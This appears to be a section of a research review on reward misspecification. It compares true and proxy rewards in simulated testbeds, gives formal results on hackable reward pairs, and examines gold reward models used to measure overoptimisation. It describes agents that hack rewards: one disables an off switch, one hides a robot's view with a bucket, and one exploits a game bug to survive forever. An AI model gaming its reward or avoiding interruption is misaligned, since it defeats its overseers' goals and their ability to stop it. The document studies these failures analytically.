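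Laidlaw and colleagues came close to running this test by swapping the labels used in the earlier experiment. Their true reward captures the patient's health, and their proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin, though the cost-based rewards in the two experiments may not match in every detail. A policy trained on the proxy alone scored −599,000 on the true reward, compared with −72,600 for the ordinary policy they started from and −43,400 for a policy trained on the true reward. They also show a policy that gave only slightly smaller doses than usual at any given moment, but under which the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range most of the time.

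The labels weren't quite consistent even in the first paper. Pan and colleagues treat cost as the true reward for the glucose task in their text, but their summary table gives the objective as "minimize health risk". The table also classes the case as an ontological misspecification, like using speed in place of commute time, but medical risk and expense are better understood as two different concerns, or perhaps as the concerns of two different patients.

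The risk measure is a better candidate for the true reward than the cost measure, at least for an agent whose job is to control blood sugar. Leaving out cost is a real defect, and a reward with both terms would be better than either alone. But training on risk alone would lead to an expensive treatment, which is less serious than the lethal one that training on cost alone could produce. If the risk measure is the true reward, the original experiment is not an example of misspecification, because the agent was trained on the right reward.

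### The political cost of early restrictions

The COVID-19 simulator has five levels of restrictions. Each day, the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the current level. The proxy reward combines infections with the severity of the restrictions, which stands for economic damage. The true reward adds a political cost.

Pan and colleagues' larger model imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller one did. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the model did well on health and the economy. It counts as misaligned because it restricted people's lives while hospitals were still fairly empty, and Pan and colleagues argue that restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke public unrest.

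Whether the larger model is worse than the smaller one depends on how heavily the true reward weighs political cost. Suppose the larger model gains 4 points on health and the economy together but incurs 10 more units of political cost. These numbers are invented, since the paper describes its rewards in words and doesn't print the weights. The larger model is then worse only if a unit of political cost counts for more than 0.4 points. With a lower weight it is better, and there is no reward hacking to report. Reasonable people could choose a weight above or below 0.4.

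Including political cost in the reward is reasonable, and leaving it out would make the reward simpler but not more neutral. Restrictions work only if people comply, and a government that loses public trust may need it months later. In a democracy, people's objections also matter in themselves, whether or not epidemiologists share them.

However, a policy can incur this penalty partly because it succeeded, since early restrictions keep hospitals empty and so come to look unnecessary. It is also unclear whose political cost is meant. An official who fears for the next election and a resident who resents staying indoors both bear one, but they might disagree about whether a wave of infections would have been preferable.

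Laidlaw and colleagues kept the labels for this task. Their proxy also omits the political cost of certain decisions, and a policy trained on it scored −29.6 on the true reward, against −12.3 for their starting policy. A policy trained on the true reward scored −2.7. These scores confirm that optimizing the proxy can lower the true reward and that a policy can learn the true reward. They can't show whether the political term has the right weight, because the true reward includes that term.

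Two of the five proxies that lowered the true reward in the original experiments therefore depend on debatable choices, one about a patient's money and one about public opinion. If a reader rejects both choices, three of the seven proxies still count as harmful, all of them in the traffic simulator.

### Off switches, boxes and whisky

The gridworlds are small enough to check a performance function almost completely. In the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A device on its path halts it half the time, and the button that disables the device lies on a longer route. Ideally, the agent neither seeks interruptions nor avoids them.

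The performance function contains no penalty for pressing the button. It equals the ordinary reward on runs without an interruption, so only the length of the detour lowers the score. One of the two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to press the button, and they note that this made a difference of only 4 points in the plots. By this measure, disabling an off switch is about as bad as walking four extra steps. If the button lay on the direct route, pressing it would not lower the score.

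According to the footnote that calls the function an imperfect approximation, using it as an objective could introduce a bias. The kind of bias depends on how interrupted runs are counted. If they count as zero, the agent gains by pressing the button to disable the device. For example, with a direct route of 8 steps and a detour of 12, leaving the device on earns 42 points half the time, or 21 on average, while disabling it earns 38 every time. If interrupted runs are left out of the average instead, an agent that has wasted many steps would benefit from an interruption, because the bad run would not count. Training on the function would therefore encourage the agent to avoid interruptions in the first case and to seek them in the second, both of which the environment was built to discourage.

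In the side-effects world, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down, which is quick but traps it permanently, or go around and push it to the right, where it can still be moved back. The performance function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Each step subtracts 1 point, so trapping the box in a corner is as bad as taking ten extra steps. These penalties work on this map because the careful route is only a little longer. If it were more than ten steps longer, the agent that traps the box would score higher than the careful one.

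The indifference method also shows that the performance function ranks doing damage above doing nothing. Suppose the careless route takes 5 steps and the careful one 7. With the 10-point penalty for trapping the box, the careless agent scores 50 − 5 − 10 = 35, the careful one scores 43, and an agent that stands still for all 100 steps scores −100. The penalty would have to exceed 145 points before standing still scored better than trapping the box. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that is safe because it does nothing may score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. They accept this because it lets them treat the performance function as the underlying ground truth for the whole task, with safety and achievement in one number. That is reasonable when the damage is a trapped box, but many people would want a robot to stand still if moving meant breaking a vase or injuring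 a passer-by.

Other performance functions would produce the intended behavior if an agent were trained on them. In the boat race, an agent trained on net progress round the track would sail laps. In the tomato-watering environment, the ordinary reward counts the plants that look watered to the robot, and a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. The performance function counts the plants that are actually watered, so an agent trained on it would gain nothing from the bucket. Leike and colleagues could write such a rule because the simulator records the state of every plant, whereas a robot in a real garden has to rely on some sensor.

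The whisky-and-gold world is unusual because its ordinary reward and performance function are identical. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the gold and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky, after which it moves at random nine times out of ten. Leike and colleagues describe the desired behaviour as walking around the whisky, but the performance function awards 5 points for drinking it. Drinking lowers the total score only because the agent then takes so long to reach the gold, losing a point with each step. An agent that could drink and lose fewer than five steps would score higher than one that walked around the whisky.

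Leike and colleagues therefore class this world as a robustness problem. If a designer thought drinking was wrong in itself and added a hidden deduction for it, the map, the moves and everything the agent observes would stay the same, but the world would become a specification problem. An agent that drank the whisky would then have hacked its reward rather than made a mistake.

### One environment, several true rewards

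The swapped labels in the glucose task are the clearest case of researchers disagreeing about an environment's true reward, but there are others. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the tomato world, and their true reward still counts watered plants. But they describe the square that fools the robot as a sprinkler, and their proxy gives the robot extra reward for standing in it, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

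Leike and colleagues had used a sprinkler to make the opposite point. They ask how an agent could know that the bucket only changes what it sees, when the same square might have been an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant. The two squares look alike to the agent. Whether standing there is a delusion or a good idea depends on what the square does to the plants, which the agent can't learn from its reward. In this case, the papers differ only in naming, because both true rewards depend on the state of the plants.

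Pan and colleagues use two different true rewards for the Atari game Riverraid in one paper. In one experiment, the true reward is for keeping the plane in the air as long as possible while moving smoothly, and the proxy underweights smoothness. In another, the true reward is the game's score, and the proxy rewards staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist run". Staying alive is therefore part of the true reward in the first experiment but part of the proxy in the second.

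Some agents in the pacifist experiment found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. A plane that isn't moving survives indefinitely and never needs to shoot, so it earned a high proxy reward. It would also seem to do well on the other experiment's true reward, since it stays alive and a motionless plane could hardly be less jerky. If that true reward contains nothing else, an agent trained on it directly might learn to exploit the same bug. (The summary table describes the objective as scoring points under smooth movement, and a requirement to score points would close the loophole.)

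Training an agent on the true reward is a useful check, but a good result doesn't prove that the reward is sound. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the hand-written true rewards of their traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks to set an upper limit on performance. In the tomato task, the policy trained this way scored 8.54, while a policy trained on the flawed proxy, with a penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour, scored 9.17 on the same true reward. Training on the true reward had therefore missed a better policy, and it could also miss a loophole in that reward.

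### How experts write rewards

All of these rewards came from specialists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether specialists make mistakes even in simple worlds. They asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward for a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

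The participants had to assign only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could also choose the learning algorithm and its settings. The simple choice of 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants also rewarded intermediate achievements such as drinking.

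The final reward failed to encode the task for 53% of participants. Booth and colleagues checked this by comparing the performance of the best policy under each participant's reward with that of the best policy under the real goal. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were on adjacent corners, but many failed when they were on opposite ones. Inverse reward design addresses the same failure, in which a reward is right for the settings its author had in mind and wrong elsewhere.

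The most common cause was that people rated how good each situation was instead of considering the total reward the agent would accumulate. 83% of participants did this at some point. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. The other two states fell in between, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. These values look sensible individually, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, while a trip to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 point per step until it gets back. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps away, which leaves the agent only about a 39% chance of arriving without thirst.

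Experts also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats another reward with the algorithm its author tested it on but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In the human study, they used a simpler test, checking whether a participant had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants to whom the test applied, or 68%. One of them tried a reward with which a standard algorithm scored about 138,000, then submitted another with which the same algorithm scored about 1,000.

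Computer experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to these participants. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents did at the real goal. They then lowered the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the versions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so how well a reward worked at one setting was almost no help in predicting how well it would work at the other.

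These findings apply only partly to true rewards. People overfit a reward by adjusting it until their agent learns from it, and someone writing a true reward has less reason to do that because no agent has to learn from it. A true reward that was written once and never adjusted should avoid overfitting. But people who rate situations one by one, without working out the totals, can get a reward for scoring wrong as easily as a reward for training.

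It also matters whether the author revises the true reward after seeing results. Knox and colleagues found that all eight research teams who described their methods had tuned their driving rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues consider this legitimate when the designer learns something about the task by watching the agent and changes the reward only to reflect that. A traffic engineer who sees a car stranded on a ramp may realise that she cares about the longest wait as well as the average one, and she would be right to add it. But if she kept adjusting the true reward until the gap between it and the proxy looked dramatic, other people could learn very little from the size of the gap.

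Booth and colleagues could call a reward wrong because they had defined the goal themselves and told the participants what it was. The participants only had to translate that goal into four numbers, and about half of them failed. Someone writing a true reward for commuting or diabetes care must first decide what the goal is. Booth and colleagues note that specifying a measure of the goal is itself hard in many tasks, and that their method wouldn't readily apply to those tasks.

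## What follows formally when the true reward differs from what matters

Experts often misstate even a simple goal, so a testbed's true reward G will usually differ somewhat from what matters, W. An experiment measures how the proxy P relates to G, but nobody computes how P relates to W, which is what most readers want to know.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

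J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂).

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises R₁ and lowers R₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A switch that raises one reward and leaves the other level does not make the rewards hackable. Whether two rewards are hackable depends on the environment and on the set of policies the agent may use.

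The definition is symmetric, because switching back from π′ to π raises R₂ and lowers R₁, so it can't be used to tell which reward is the true one. Skalse and colleagues considered breaking the symmetry by looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy rises. This gives the same definition, since π followed by π′ is already such a sequence.

Unhackability is not transitive. P and W can be hackable even if P and G are unhackable and so are G and W. Skalse and colleagues show this with a constant reward, which is unhackable with every other reward because no change of policy alters its value. If unhackability were transitive, any two rewards would be unhackable with each other, since each is unhackable with the constant reward.

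Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot shows the same thing with less artificial rewards. The robot may clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and a reward lists the points for each room in that order. They compare [1, 1, 0] with [1, 1, 1], and separately [1, 1, 1] with [1, 1.5, 2]. This reference combines the two comparisons by setting P = [1, 1, 0], G = [1, 1, 1] and W = [1, 1.5, 2].

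| Rooms cleaned | P | G | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| all three | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

P and G are unhackable because a rise in P never lowers G. Combinations that score 0 under P score 0 or 1 under G, those that score 1 score 1 or 2, and those that score 2 score 2 or 3. G and W are also unhackable, because G counts the rooms cleaned and cleaning more rooms always gives a higher W. But P and W are hackable, because the attic scores 1 and the kitchen 0 under P, while the attic scores 1 and the kitchen 2 under W.

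Suppose training on P moves the robot from the kitchen to the attic. P rises from 0 to 1 and W falls by half, but G stays at 1, so the experimenters record no loss.

If P and G are unhackable, and so are G and W, then P and W can conflict only where G has a tie, because when G is higher for one policy than for another, neither P nor W can be lower for it. Skalse and colleagues note that the outer two rewards are also unhackable if the middle reward makes every distinction that they make. In a testbed, the true reward would have to be at least as fine-grained as what matters.

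A small change to W also breaks the second link. If the kitchen is worth 3 under W instead of 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen under G (2 to 1) but lower under W (2.5 to 3).

### Policies that use chance

So far the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If it can also choose at random, G and W become hackable even with the original numbers. A robot that always cleans the attic and adds the bedroom one day in five averages 1.2 under G, more than the 1 for a robot that cleans only the kitchen. But it averages only 1.3 under W, while the kitchen robot gets 2.

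Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many situations and actions. On the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards put all policies in the same order. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.)

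The proof relies on the return being a weighted sum of a policy's visit counts. These counts record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The weights are the rewards, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, and the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction, some adjustment raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

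G isn't constant in any useful testbed, and W isn't constant either. So unless G and W rank all possible policies in the same order, some change of policy raises G and lowers W. Almost every true reward is therefore a proxy in the sense that a change of policy can raise it while lowering its target. The exceptions are rewards equivalent to their target, such as a count of laps for someone who wants only laps. The same problem arises among competent agents, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best score.

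Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict", because a single reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable even if no agent would ever find those policies. They point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank such behaviour low. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell whether the trained policy does good or harm just from knowing that two rewards are hackable.

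Experimenters also compare only the policies they have trained, not all possible ones. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a partner that is unhackable with it without being equivalent or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line if, for example, the robot can only choose to clean the attic never, every other day or daily. Any reward must then increase with how often the robot cleans, decrease with it, or be equal for all three policies, so no partner can agree only in part.

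The finite result shows that a suitable reward function to pair with W exists, but not that G, as written, is one. To find out whether G and W rank any two of twenty trained policies in opposite orders, someone has to judge the policies by W.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues want their definition to exclude agents trained on the exact negative of the true reward, which isn't a reasonable proxy, and agents whose results are merely mediocre, which haven't necessarily hacked anything. They handle both cases using a base policy, the baseline of ordinary behaviour from their experiments. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if some policy that maximises it falls below the base policy, J(π, G) < J(π_base, G). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback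 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

The verdict still depends on which reward is treated as the true one, even if all the correlations are high. Suppose the base policy is a housekeeper who cleans the attic on half of all days, the bedroom on half, and the kitchen on 99 days in 100, with each choice independent of the others. Across days, the correlation between P and G is 0.99, between G and W 0.98, and between P and W 0.96. P omits the kitchen, the room that matters most, but this hardly affects the correlations because she almost always cleans it.

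A robot that maximises P cleans the attic and bedroom every day, but cleaning the kitchen does not increase P. If the robot skips the kitchen, it averages 2 points under G, compared with the housekeeper's 1.99, so it is not reward hacking when judged by G. Under W it averages 2.5, compared with her 3.23.

### How far correlation carries

If G correlates well with both P and W, the correlation between P and W can still be much weaker. To see how weak, rescale each reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's behaviour. Let a be the correlation between P and G, and b the correlation between G and W. P and W then each split into a part that follows G and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with G:

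P = aG + √(1 − a²) · U

W = bG + √(1 − b²) · V

U and V also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now multiply the two lines and take the average. G² averages 1, and the products of G with U or V average 0. This leaves

corr(P, W) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(U, V).

No correlation is lower than −1, so

corr(P, W) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

| corr(P, G) | corr(G, W) | Lowest possible corr(P, W) | corr(P, W) if the leftovers are unrelated |
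|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

For positive a and b, the bound is above zero only if a² + b² is greater than 1, so two correlations of 0.7 don't guarantee a positive relation between the trained reward and what matters.

The worst case occurs when the two leftovers are exact opposites, and the highway example could come close to this. If P is average speed and W includes fairness to each driver, P scores stranding cars on the ramp higher than the effect on the average commute justifies, and W scores it lower.

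*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty by training a policy against a set of rewards that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one. Experimenters could similarly check a result against many versions of W that correlate well with G when scoring it. But any such correlation still describes only the sampled behaviour.

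### Angles between rewards

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two rewards without a base policy. They treat each reward as a direction in the space of visit counts, remove any component that can't affect how policies rank, and measure the angle between what remains. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

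For the cleaning robot, the angle is about 35 degrees between P and G, 15 between G and W, and 49 between P and W. No angle can exceed the sum of the other two. This is the correlation bound in geometric form, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and the right-hand side of the bound is the cosine of the sum. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 45.6 degrees, so two of them add up to just over 90 degrees. However, the two measures can't be substituted for each other in a calculation, because they use different weights. A correlation gives most weight to what the base policy does often, while the angle between rewards doesn't depend on any policy.

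Karwowski and colleagues also prove exactly when a reward W within an angle θ of G can rank two policies in the opposite order. If G falls when the agent moves from one policy to the other, the slope of the fall is its size divided by the distance between the two policies' visit counts. Some W within θ of G reverses the ranking if and only if this slope, divided by the steepest slope G allows, is below sin θ. For an angle of 25.8 degrees, whose cosine is 0.9, the threshold is 0.44. A small fall in G that accompanies a large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence about W.

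The same geometry explains why a reward other than P often rises early in training and falls later. The achievable visit counts form a solid with flat faces. From a point inside it, moving straight along P also raises any reward whose direction is less than 90 degrees from P. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the other reward.

The robot shows how this can happen to W but not to G. Suppose it can clean at most one room a day, and it starts by cleaning each of the three rooms on 20% of days and idling on the other 40%. Training on P first replaces the idle days with cleaning the attic and bedroom, until the robot cleans each of those on 40% of days and the kitchen on 20%. After that, P can rise only if the robot cleans the kitchen less often, which leads to 50% each for the attic and bedroom and 0% for the kitchen. P goes from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1. G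 goes from 0.6 to 1 and stays there. W rises from 0.9 to 1.4, then drops to 1.25.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small artificial environments, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards and varying degrees of optimisation. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so this pattern of harm was much less common than hackability, which is nearly universal among pairs of rewards. Random rewards may be a poor guide to rewards that people design, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to a real G and W.

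### When a fall in G is also a fall in W

A large enough fall in G does guarantee a fall in W, provided that someone can limit the error in G. Express both rewards in the same units, and suppose that their returns differ by at most ε for each of two policies. If G falls by d between the first policy and the second, then

J(π₁, W) − J(π₂, W) ≥ (J(π₁, G) − ε) − (J(π₂, G) + ε) = d − 2ε.

A fall in G of more than 2ε therefore means that W also falls. In the invented highway example with twenty cars, blocking the ramp raised the average commute from 45 seconds to 52. If the measure is within 3 seconds of what matters for both policies, blocking the ramp is worse by at least 1 second. If it could be off by 4 seconds for each policy, the comparison doesn't show which policy is better.

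The bound is conservative because it assumes that the two errors have opposite signs. Only the difference between the errors can distort the comparison, so an error that is the same for both policies cancels out. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that always exceeds the real reward by a constant, which ranks policies correctly even though its values are wrong.

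Small errors at each step can produce a large ε. If G and W differ by up to 0.1 points per step, their totals can differ by 30 points over 300 steps. Errors in the simulator add to this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same two-error argument for a pair of simulators that predict different consequences for the same action. Suppose their probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, each step earns between 0 and 1, and the discount makes about 100 steps count. Out of a possible 100 points, one policy can then score almost 50 points higher than another in one simulator and almost 50 points lower in the other.

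### Why the error is hard to know

Experimenters can estimate ε for ordinary behaviour by asking people to judge some runs and comparing their judgements with G. The estimate becomes less reliable as training moves the agent away from that behaviour. A theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues makes this precise. They state it for a proxy and a true reward, but with G and W in those roles it becomes

gain in W ≥ (1/b) · (gain in G − √((1 − b²) · χ²)).

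Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and b is the correlation between G and W. The quantity χ² measures how unusual the new behaviour is for the base policy. If a policy always does something that the base policy does one time in n, then χ² = n − 1.

The housekeeper cleans all three rooms on about one day in four. For a robot that does so every day, any gain in G above roughly 0.4 standard deviations guarantees a gain in W, and the actual gain is 1.4. But she cleans the attic and bedroom without the kitchen on only one day in 400. For a robot that always does this, G would have to rise by more than 4 standard deviations to guarantee a gain in W, which no robot could achieve with three rooms. By the same reasoning, a fall in G guarantees a fall in W if it exceeds the same threshold. If the agent does something the base policy never does, the theorem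 gives no guarantee.

Wahi derives a similar limit for language models, based on how far a system's answers have shifted from those of the original model. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples can shift the answers enough to raise the limit on the change in error to 1.9, when the largest possible change is 2. Wahi calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

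A reward can also be correct almost everywhere and still fail under optimisation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is wrong in only one situation, where the agent has reached a stepping stone towards its goal. The proxy gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the points it gives the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can score again, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay on the stepping stone forever. If G contained the same mistake, it would look almost perfect in a check across all situations.

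Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why optimisation tends to make the error worse when a reward omits something people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. They prove that if the reward includes only some of the attributes and the agent's behaviour settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This happens because, while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it to increase one that the reward includes.

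One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. What matters is their sum. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers train on revenue and quality only. Now add a more careful true reward, G, that also counts diversity but still omits well-being. With an invented starting point and no attribute below zero, training might go as follows:

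| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | P | G | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 6.3 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

G is better than P because it eventually shows a decline. But W peaks in the second row and G in the third, so experimenters who stopped training at the highest G would have stopped too late. G also understates the damage, since it falls by 1.7 from its peak while W falls by 5.9.

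The difference between G and W in each row is the community's well-being, which neither P nor G includes. Nobody trained the agent to exploit this flaw in G, but training on P used up well-being because P omits it. A true reward is usually protected because the agent doesn't train on it. That protection fails for anything that both rewards leave out and that competes with what P counts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute are one way to meet the second condition. Their model assumes all attributes compete for the same resources, so it doesn't cover harmless omissions such as passengers' comfort in the earlier traffic example.

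They also prove a more encouraging result about small changes. Suppose the proxy covers the attributes where a little extra of the limited resource would do people the most good, and the agent gives up other attributes only to gain those. Then every increase in the proxy near the starting point also increases what people value. The theorem guarantees such a region exists but gives no general size for it, and P and G may both continue their trends when the agent leaves it.

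## When a large reward model serves as the gold standard

The true rewards in the simulators are formulas that a critic can read, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until it usually gives the chosen response the higher score. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that score well.

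Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use the scores. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user gets only the top one. The language model doesn't change, but a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores too highly by mistake.

Both methods can lead to reward hacking, which reward-model researchers also call overoptimisation. To find out when this starts, researchers need a second measure of response quality at many stages of optimisation.

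### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive because the effects were small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Instead, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human comparisons, and defined its output as the ground truth.

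A language model wrote pairs of responses. The gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing. The labels contain no noise, so if the gold model gives one response 0.71 and the other 0.70, the label favours the first. The researchers then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

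They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the responses have shifted from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for a single response and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, these two curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

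The score starts at zero for the original model. In both curves, α sets how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β sets how quickly the gain erodes as the responses move further from the original ones. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and has slipped to 1.16 by n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). (That curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

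Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

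They also offer an explanation for each coefficient. Noise in the proxy's scores affects α. The highest-scoring responses owe their scores partly to luck, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

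These findings all concern the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Labellers may choose a response that only appears to match their intent. In an experiment they cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. They say the main limitation of their work is that "this additional source of overoptimization is not captured". They also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

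### Error that the proxy inherits

A small calculation shows why the experiment can't detect the mismatch with human intent. Gao and colleagues give a formula for one layer of error, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. The two-layer model below extends it by separating the gold reward from what matters:

G = W + E

P = G + Z

Suppose the proxy's score P is the sum of W, E and Z, where W is what matters, E is the gold model's error, and Z is the error the proxy adds when it learns from the gold model's labels. Let all three be independent and normally distributed with mean 0, with Var(W) = 1 and Var(E) = Var(Z) = 0.5. The variance of P is then 2. Because the variables are independent and normal, each contributes on average to a given value of P in proportion to its share of the variance, which is half for W and a quarter each for E and Z.

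For responses with a proxy score of 2, W contributes 1.0 of that score on average, E contributes 0.5 and Z contributes 0.5. Their expected gold score is therefore 1.5, so the experimenters see the proxy overstate quality by 0.5. But the expected value of W is only 1.0, so the proxy actually overstates quality by 1.0. The experimenters miss half of this because the gold model makes the same error.

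More data from the same experiment wouldn't help, because P and G depend only on the sum W + E. Any other split of the sum's variance of 1.5 between W and E would produce the same measurements. The selected responses would be worth 1.5 if the gold model were perfect, but only 0.3 if W accounted for 0.3 of the 1.5.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nobody can work out from the scores alone how much error the judges share. The proof holds for any number of judges and doesn't assume normal errors. Adding any function h of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same.

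The table compares four arrangements, each with a selected proxy score of 2. In the last, the proxy learned from another source, and its errors have variance 1 and are unrelated to the gold model's.

| Proxy | Expected G | Expected W |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy trained on the gold model's labels | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Average of five such proxies with independent Z | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| A perfect copy of the gold model | 2.00 | 1.33 |
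| A proxy whose errors are unrelated to the gold model's | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the proxy is a perfect copy of the gold model, the gap between their scores disappears, but the responses are still worth only 1.33. In the last row, the gold model is as inaccurate as before, but its score is right on average because selection on the proxy doesn't favour responses that the gold model overrates. A rather inaccurate gold model can therefore still give the right average score, provided that the proxy doesn't share its errors.

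The model covers only noise. Gao and colleagues note that their own formula implies that the gold score always rises with the proxy score, whereas they observed the gold score falling. Shared errors could be worse outside the range of ordinary responses. If the gold model overrates very long answers, the proxy learns to do the same from its labels, and both scores can keep rising even as the answers become too long for readers.

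### How independent later gold standards are

Researchers who use a gold standard therefore need to ask where its errors come from and whether the proxy shares them. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a survey of image generation, notes more generally that if the evaluator is closely related to the training reward, a higher score is not necessarily independent evidence that the images better match what people want.

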